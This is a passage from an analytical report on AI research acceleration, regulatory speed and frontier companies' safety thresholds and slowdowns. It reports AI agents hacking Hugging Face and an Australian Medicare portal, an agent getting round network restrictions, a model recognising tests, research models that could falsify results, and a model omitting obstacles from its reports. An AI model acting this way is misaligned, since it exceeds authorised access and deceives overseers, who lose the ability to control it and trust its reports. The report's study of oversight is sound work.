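| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
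| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AGI, as Alexander defines it | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts' median, if before 2100) |

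Alexander's figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. A system could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher while being a poor lawyer, so such a system could easily arrive years before AGI. But definitions explain only part of the gap, because top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts rather than a 90th-percentile professional, and Lifland and colleagues still expect it about two decades sooner. They think automated research would quickly produce the other capabilities, and the median panellist evidently disagrees. The panel also answered before METR's report, so its next survey will show whether that evidence changed the panellists' forecasts.

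### From capability to effects in the wider world

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. If both are severe, AI and the economy improve together over decades. If only the automation bottlenecks are severe, a company could have superintelligence while the world outside has barely changed.

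Physical experiments are one reason to expect a lag. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of which go to trials in patients, speeding up everything else can't bring the total below six years. The trials take time because researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover or suffer side effects. Better predictions could mean fewer failed trials, but someone would first have to show that the predictions were reliable.

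Supply chains add another delay. If the world had a million capable robots and its factories could double that number every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. AI could improve the robots' design overnight, but the factories would still need metal, motors, chips and electricity, and the industries that supply them would have to grow too.

Then organisations have to adopt the technology. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, though AI has so far spread faster. Observer expects the AI already in use to take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets, even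 if all progress stopped today.

The comparison with computers may overstate the lag, because advanced AI might help companies reorganise around it, as computers could not. Some effects also need no adoption. Alexander expects hacking to alarm people before biological weapons do, partly because it requires no laboratory supplies, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was only testing them. A slow economic response would therefore give little protection against a dangerous system. It could even hide one, because companies may keep their best research systems for internal use. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this expected companies to do so.

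### What to watch over the next year

Near-term results partly test long-term views. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off, so benchmarks alone will not settle when it will arrive.

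Research judgement would be more informative, because Lifland and colleagues treat it as the main ability that AI still lacks. therandomarchivist reports results from TasteVal, a benchmark of that ability. Performance has recently doubled about every three months when measured by how much experimental compute good choices save, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Jack Clark moved his expected date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 after new results on AI's creativity and judgement. That change was premature if the slower measure is the better guide.

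Ordinary economic growth in 2027 would fit both kinds of forecast, given the lag. These observations would distinguish between them better:

| What to watch until late 2027 | Favours a fast forecast | Favours a slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of the best public models | Climbs well above 14 points a year | Stays near 14 |
| Outside assessments of other companies | AI-driven speed-ups close to Anthropic's | Small increases, as OpenAI found in its own study |
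| A repeat assessment at Anthropic | AI's contribution is well above 1.7 times | It levels off or falls once the company has caught up with its rivals |
| Open-ended research questions | Agents produce papers that the original researchers would accept | Agents still settle on an approach too early |
| TasteVal's measure of final quality | Doubles in a few months | Still takes more than a year to double |
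| Staffing of AI research | A company hands whole research programmes to AI | People still choose the experiments and judge the results |

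## Comparing the speed of institutions with the speed of AI progress

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would give governments about a year to prepare. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI law to being able to enforce its rules for the most capable models. Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". But governments have sometimes acted within weeks, as in the US bank rescue of 2008. Whether they could keep pace with AI depends on which parts of their response are slow and whether an emergency would speed them up.

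### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who co-edited a book on the pacing problem, sees a mismatch between regulation and new technology in scope as well as speed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he explains that regulators traditionally look at whether something is safe and works, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy that are outside the regulators' remit. Similarly, an agency that checks AI products before sale may never see a model that a company uses only for its own research.

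The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Faster progress leaves less time between those two points. If progress were ten times as fast, a gap of two years would shrink to about ten weeks.

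Larry Downes put the mismatch more strongly in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, writing that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). If this is literally true, the gap can only grow, but the law does not have to change every time the technology does. For example, a duty to report a break-in within three days works as well for a model released next year as for one released today.

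Rules that depend on technical thresholds become outdated faster. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company can match a model at that threshold two years later with a ninth of the compute, and the presumption would not apply.

Some scholars propose avoiding slow legislation with "soft law", such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) makes this case for AI. Soft law is quicker to write because no legislature has to pass it. For the same reason, companies can usually ignore it, and they are most tempted to when a competitor is close behind.

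### Five stages of a response

A response to a new danger normally goes through five stages:

- Noticing: someone with the responsibility to act learns of the problem.
- Agreeing: the people whose consent is necessary settle on what to do.
- Authorizing: a public body gains the legal power to do it.
- Building capacity: that body hires staff, writes technical standards and obtains equipment and data.
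- Enforcing: it uses the power, and the people or companies concerned change what they do.

The stages can overlap, and a government can complete some of them before the danger appears. Speeding up one stage can save no more time than that stage added to the total, as in the earlier calculation for a research project with some tasks that AI can't do.

### The EU AI Act

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table shows the Act's progress up to the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

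| Stage | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Proposal, April 2021 | Political deal, December 2023 | 32 months |
| Authorizing | Political deal | Entry into force, August 2024 | 8 months |
| Building capacity | Entry into force | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 24 months |

The table has no entry for noticing the problem because the Commission had not foreseen general-purpose models when it wrote the proposal. It had classified AI systems by the risk of their uses, and a general-purpose model has no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its negotiating position. The final law also regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) explains.

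Negotiators agreed on rules for a new kind of technology about a year after most people had heard of it. They could do this because a suitable bill had already been proposed. Even so, the Commission could not enforce the rules until three years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

Much of the delay since then has come from building capacity. Companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaching those duties until a year later. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents and access to models, and that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide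 turnover or €15 million.

National governments were slower. They had to name their authorities by August 2025, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* counts only eight countries with a listed contact point by March 2026.

These delays led the EU to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Duties that should have begun in August 2026 will now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will begin in August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it took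 effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The amendment took eight months even though giving companies more time is easier to agree on than a new restriction.

The same amendment also introduced a new restriction fairly quickly. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. It could act that quickly because it made the requests under an older law, the Digital Services Act, and already had staff in place.

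Enforcement against the developers of the most capable models has only started. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Campaigners and researchers are urging the Commission to go further if necessary, first by evaluating models and eventually by removing them from the market or imposing fines. Four months of gathering information is normal for an investigation that might end in court, but it would be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

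### How governments acted quickly in 2008 and 2020

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to stabilise the banks. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7% that day. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, and the president signed it within hours. On 28 October, 43 days after Lehman failed, the Treasury invested $115 billion in eight large banks.

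Pandemic relief was about as fast. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and signed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks later, and payments began to reach bank accounts in mid-April. The first Covid vaccine took longer, but far less time than vaccines usually do. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the US drug regulator authorized a vaccine 11 months later, on 11 December.

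Existing agencies made much of this speed possible. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve already knew the banks they had to rescue, and the tax authority already had millions of people's bank details. The drug regulator had been able to authorize medicines in emergencies since 2004. Treasury officials had also drafted a bank rescue plan in April 2008, and scientists had spent years studying coronaviruses and the technology behind the new vaccines. The US government paid for doses before the trials ended, so companies could build up production during testing.

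Spending money solved much of each problem, and everybody could see the crisis. Members of Congress who voted against the bank rescue watched share prices fall that afternoon.

The 2008 crisis also shows how much longer it takes to restrict an industry than to give it money. Congress passed its main banking reform in July 2010, almost two years after Lehman failed. Banks did not have to comply with the reform's best-known rule, which limits their trading for their own profit, until July 2015. An AI company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably need limits or supervision more than money, so the seven years it took to restrict banks are a more worrying precedent than the 43 days it took to give them money.

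Governments can impose restrictions quickly, as many did in March 2020 when they ordered businesses to close within days. But they already had emergency powers in public health, and anyone walking past could see whether a shop was open. Limits on automated AI research would be harder to check, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers.

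Governments facing an AI emergency would lack much of what helped them in 2008 and 2020. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. A government could buy more chips for testing, but it could not expand from 36 evaluators to several hundred in a month, because few people have the skills and many of them work for AI companies. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Legislators might then have no public signal, such as a falling share index, to bring them together.

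### How long two incidents took to come to light

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a fairly quick sequence of events. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

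In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending got past the access controls of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, though there is no evidence that it reached patients' records. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government documents reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

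| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to the national cyber security authority | 88 |
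| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

The government could have been quicker, but even if it had responded immediately, the public would have learned of the breach only two weeks earlier. When OpenAI first told the government about the breach by email, 83 of the 97 days between the breach and its public disclosure had already passed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

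OpenAI took at least four weeks to report an incident it had already recorded. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A legal deadline could shorten that delay, but not the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI found the incident during a review that began partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Without that breach, OpenAI might have discovered the incident much later.

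Two incidents at one company can't establish a typical delay. A company would also probably take less time to notice that its own research was speeding up than to find one bad run among billions. Outsiders might still learn of the speedup late. METR's estimate for Anthropic included models the company had finished training from July onward, but the estimate only became public in November.

### Converting a delay into years of progress

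To find how much AI progress happens during a delay, measured in years at the former pace, multiply the delay by the speed-up:

progress at the former pace = delay × speed-up

If AI progress runs at twice its former pace, a law that takes five years arrives after ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress runs at ten times its former pace, an emergency response that takes three months arrives after two and a half years' worth, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table shows the same calculation for the cases above.

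| Response | Time taken | Progress at twice the former pace | Progress at ten times the former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, from Lehman's failure to the first investments | 43 days | 3 months | 14 months |
| Medicare breach, from access to public disclosure | 97 days | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 16 months | 7 years |
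| First Covid vaccine, from genome to authorization | 11 months | 22 months | 9 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 5.3 years | 11 years | 53 years |

If AI progresses at twice its former pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, emergency action still works well and amendments to existing laws may arrive in time, but new laws probably will not. At ten times the former pace, even the bank rescue would have arrived after what used to be more than a year of progress.

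The multiplication assumes that the speed-up stays constant. If progress keeps accelerating, more of it happens during a response that starts later. In the example where progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, slightly more than three months' worth of progress happens during a three-month response that begins on the first day. If the same response begins after 14 months, the figure is about 17 months' worth. A government would therefore gain more from noticing early than from cutting a few weeks from the later stages.

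The conversion has limits. The speed-up may be confined to one company, or to coding and other areas that matter little to the law in question. An institution can also fall several years' worth of progress behind without failing, unless something happens in that time that it needed to prevent and cannot undo.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They therefore think the speed of AI research is the wrong thing to worry about. Deployment takes time because it requires products, new habits, reorganised workplaces and often changes in the law. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them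 on a given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. A better design does not give an AI system more hospital data, a factory to build what it invents, or permission to run a power grid. These limits lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. Institutions can act wherever such a limit applies.

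This argument is strong where many organisations have to adopt AI before it has an effect. It is consistent with the diffusion gap discussed in the previous section, and it suggests that governments would have years to adapt tax, education and employment law even if AI research sped up tenfold.

The argument is much weaker when the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, where the developer is also the first user. The agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were running inside OpenAI, so they could do harm without anyone else adopting them.

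Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against attacks from any source, for example by fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think this is better than restricting models because frontier capabilities become publicly available within a few months. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, which defenders used to make software safer even though attackers had the same tools.

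That precedent depends on defenders getting the tools at about the same time. If a company kept its best models for its own research and progressed ten times as fast as before, a three-month lead over the public would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Hospitals and utilities would defend themselves with models from before the explosion. Resilience would still help, particularly the physical measures, but governments would have to build it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that the US government is good at this, because decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened it.

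Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* treats recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement. The AI 2027 team expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years to produce models that can do things Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't. The team may be right about persuasion or forecasting, but its view is less plausible for physical limits such as the length of clinical trials.

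### Laws that already apply

Institutions can also use existing laws without first having to agree on and authorize new ones. Laws on hacking, negligence, fraud and consumer protection cover AI companies even though they don't mention AI. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful before anything goes wrong.

How these laws apply to AI agents is often unclear. Hacking offences usually require that someone meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend in the Medicare breach. A court might still find the company negligent, but someone would first have to notice the harm, and the case could take years. None of these laws prohibits a company from using AI internally to build a better AI that builds another. They would apply only after the systems had harmed someone, and no company could pay damages for a large enough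 catastrophe.

### AI that speeds up institutions

If AI can do a researcher's work, it should also be able to do much of an official's. Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking, and they note that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to make each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient.

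AI would probably help most with noticing problems. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, far more than people could read. Continuous monitoring by OpenAI could have saved weeks of the 97 days, if the company had reported what it found. An AI system could also have flagged OpenAI's email to Services Australia within seconds, but that would have saved only a day and a half.

The other stages contain work that AI can't simply take over. Suppose that drafting, analysis and translation made up half of the 5.3 years that the EU AI Act took, and AI did all of it instantly. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, the remaining 2.7 years would still bring as much progress as 27 years at the former pace. Most of that time would go to negotiation between governments and parties, consultation, and giving companies notice before they have to comply. Some of these steps could be shorter,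 but they give people a say in the rules and a chance to catch mistakes.

During a software intelligence explosion, the company would also have better AI than the officials supervising it. A ministry that takes a year to approve new software could be using a model ten years' worth of progress behind the company's. The ministry would need access to the company's current systems and some independent way of checking them, because it could not safely rely on those systems for information about their own developer.

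## Setting company thresholds and deciding when to slow down

Companies see an acceleration in AI research before anyone else does, and they can stop a training run the same day. Since 2023, the largest developers have published policies that set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous, and that commit the company to precautions once a model reaches them. OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, but never because a model had reached a threshold for AI research.

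### The thresholds and what they trigger

The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Stronger security against theft of the model, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
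| Anthropic, October 2024 | "Dramatic acceleration": two years of AI progress in one | Security that can resist thieves backed by a state, and probably a similar written case |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The same effect as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
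| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security still, and the same review |

Anthropic set its second threshold at 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a single year. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would be about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

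Whether a company has reached such a threshold can depend on the baseline. If a company's effective compute had been growing 20-fold a year and its progress became twice as fast, the yearly growth would be 400-fold, well short of 1,000. METR's baseline was Anthropic's own pace in 2024 and 2025, so a doubling by METR's measure might not count as one under the policy.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher, because it requires progress to become five times as fast as in 2024. The warning could also come late. In OpenAI's example, a generation of improvement takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must last "several months". If that means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it met this test. The superhuman research agent is supposed to give an earlier warning, but someone has to decide what counts as superhuman.

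OpenAI attaches fewer specific precautions to its High threshold for AI research than to its High threshold for cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also asks for safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, before large-scale internal use. This difference is strange, because a model that does AI research matters most when it is used internally. OpenAI partly makes up for it by requiring a report on such safeguards when a High model can also act alone for long periods.

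OpenAI can decide which safeguards to use without approval from anyone outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It then rewrote the policy and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the commitment weakest in a close race, where no company has a significant lead and all are under the most pressure to cut corners.

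The new policy relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic argues publicly that its models are safe enough. The report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its May review, METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected that the survey was small, that Anthropic had not considered acceleration before full automation, and that it had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

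METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a major field of research. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but its report had not shown this. Customers had been using the model for about three months by the time of METR's review, so the review could improve the next report but could not have prevented a mistake with this one.

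When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, it took into account models it had not yet built. That is sensible, because a company that counts only finished models will always find out late that it has met a threshold.

The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. McCandlish had promised a few days earlier that Anthropic's analysis of its own pace would also cover where the company stands in relation to its policy, as well as "new steps" on safety and security. He did not announce a pause in the statement quoted by ETV Bharat.

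### OpenAI's first High rating for AI research

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released with it, does not meet the threshold. The description of Astra as the first covers only public releases, so a model OpenAI kept for internal use could have met the threshold earlier.

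OpenAI used five kinds of test. The models had to:

- find out why real OpenAI research experiments had failed;
- write faster low-level programs for an OpenAI chip;
- speed up the training of a small language model;
- improve an existing model by further training it;
- build models for machine-learning competitions.

therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut training time on the third test by about 43% and Sol by about 15%. Training was therefore 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's.

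The threshold describes a model's effect on every researcher at the company, which these tests do not measure. A model could do well on all five and still save researchers little time if they spend most of their day on other work. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. That is reasonable, but outsiders can check only the test scores.

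The High rating requires better security, and most of OpenAI's changes were security improvements. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI let more staff use Astra for coding, it tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

The day after the release, OpenAI described further safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online anyway. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

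These measures address real dangers. In the system card, OpenAI describes how a research model could alter test results, plant flaws in software or mislead researchers about an experiment, and so compromise later models. But the measures restrict what a model can do without limiting how fast the company improves it. OpenAI did not have to slow down at High, and it released the model.

### The slowdowns of July to September 2026

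OpenAI's earlier slowdowns are a better test of whether a company will stop work when it sees a danger.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its most advanced models, including Astra | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach in July |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | The largest until 28 August | Training systems did not yet meet new security requirements |
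| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Not published | Signs in early August that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity |
| Training of its most capable models | From late September until shortly before 17 November | An agent had got past restrictions on internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorized |

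Details of the first two come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI made all five decisions itself. The first followed an actual break-in, and the company's policy called for the third, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Rapid progress in OpenAI's own research also played a part, and the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that this progress had made the work on safeguards more urgent.

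The third case is the closest precedent for what would happen if a model became Critical for AI research, because the policy requires the same halt in both cases. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had, and in the same post judged its safeguards good enough for release. In the 25 days between the announcements, it delayed parts of the model's development but did not stop all of it. The policy allows this if OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides which are suitable.

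The delays did produce some results. OpenAI used the Hugging Face breach to design a test in which a model could attack nearby security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, thezvi notes that Astra is good at recognising when it is being tested, so it may behave worse when it thinks it isn't.

The extra monitoring in the new safeguards also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but the safeguards weren't enough. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got round the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI completely cut off its models' internet access only after that incident, according to Bloomberg's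 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which omits known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra does. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than the scrapped version, but the delay did not fully solve the problem.

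### Why each company may continue

Suppose two companies, A and B, would both prefer a slower race, and each has to choose whether to slow down without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with 4 the best.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

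If company B slows, company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing. Companies do face this pressure to continue. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading.

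Verification helps because it lets each company slow down on the condition that the other does. Suppose they agree to slow down for a year, and the numbers in the table are payoffs per month. A company that secretly continues gains 1 a month until its rival notices. After that, both continue, and the cheater loses 1 a month compared with keeping the agreement. If the rival notices after one month, the cheater gains 1 and then loses 11. If the rival takes nine months to notice, the cheater gains 9 and then loses only 3.

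A fixed end date weakens the agreement, because a company that cheats in the last month has nothing to lose. A rival that expects this has a reason to cheat a month earlier. It would be safer to end the slowdown when both companies meet an agreed safety condition.

The checks also have to be fast. If progress were ten times faster than before, a month of cheating would bring what used to be ten months' worth of progress. METR took 12 weeks from first access to Anthropic's records to publishing its assessment, which is much too slow for this purpose.

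The payoffs in the table are for companies that would most like to be ahead alone. A company that thought its own lead might end in catastrophe could value being ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. Slowing would then be its best choice whenever its rival slowed, so it would need only proof that the rival had done so. The more seriously companies take their own warnings, the less an agreement has to deter cheating.

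### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that leading companies take in outside evaluators such as METR. He also wanted companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate.

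Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also backed the proposal. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation.

METR's autumn study did not fulfil the pledge. McCandlish said in November that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators, but he did not say whether any of them had started work. The pledge still has no start date, named evaluator or published terms of access.

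The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. An evaluator checking a slowdown could confirm each week that a company had stayed within an agreed limit on training runs or on the computing used by AI researchers, without publishing the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A rival would learn whether the company was complying, but not how to build a better model.

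### Whether voluntary slowing is worth it

A company can slow down far sooner than a government can force it to. OpenAI began and ended its first pause within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, while the European Commission was still asking for details in late November. A company can also stop one risky run and let the rest continue, whereas a law would probably be less precise.

The usual objection is that if a careful company slows down alone, a less careful one will take the lead. Even if every leading company slowed down, others could catch up. Chips would also keep accumulating during a long slowdown, so progress might jump once it ended. Outsiders may also suspect the motives of competitors who agree to slow down together. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* links to a report of critics accusing the companies of seeking control of the market.

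The objection is weak against short pauses to fix a particular problem. A two-week pause gives a rival at most two weeks, and another break-in could do far more damage. The objection is much stronger against one company slowing its research for a year, which would probably change who leads more than how fast the field moves. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki wants companies to keep strengthening safeguards as they develop better models, and to coordinate a slowdown when they need time to build confidence in them.

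OpenAI has also written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Companies have not yet reached that limit, so it does not restrict them today. If METR is right, AI has already made Anthropic's progress much faster while people still lead the work. A company could speed up much more without breaking such a promise.

### How thresholds fail

Vague wording in a threshold lets a company decide late that it has been crossed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September 2026, the median researcher using coding agents already went through more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Some people would have called the intern a highly capable research assistant, but the first High rating for a released model came two months later. OpenAI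 may have been right both times, since an intern is not a mid-career engineer. A threshold such as "AI saves the median researcher half of their working time, in a randomized trial" would leave less room for argument.

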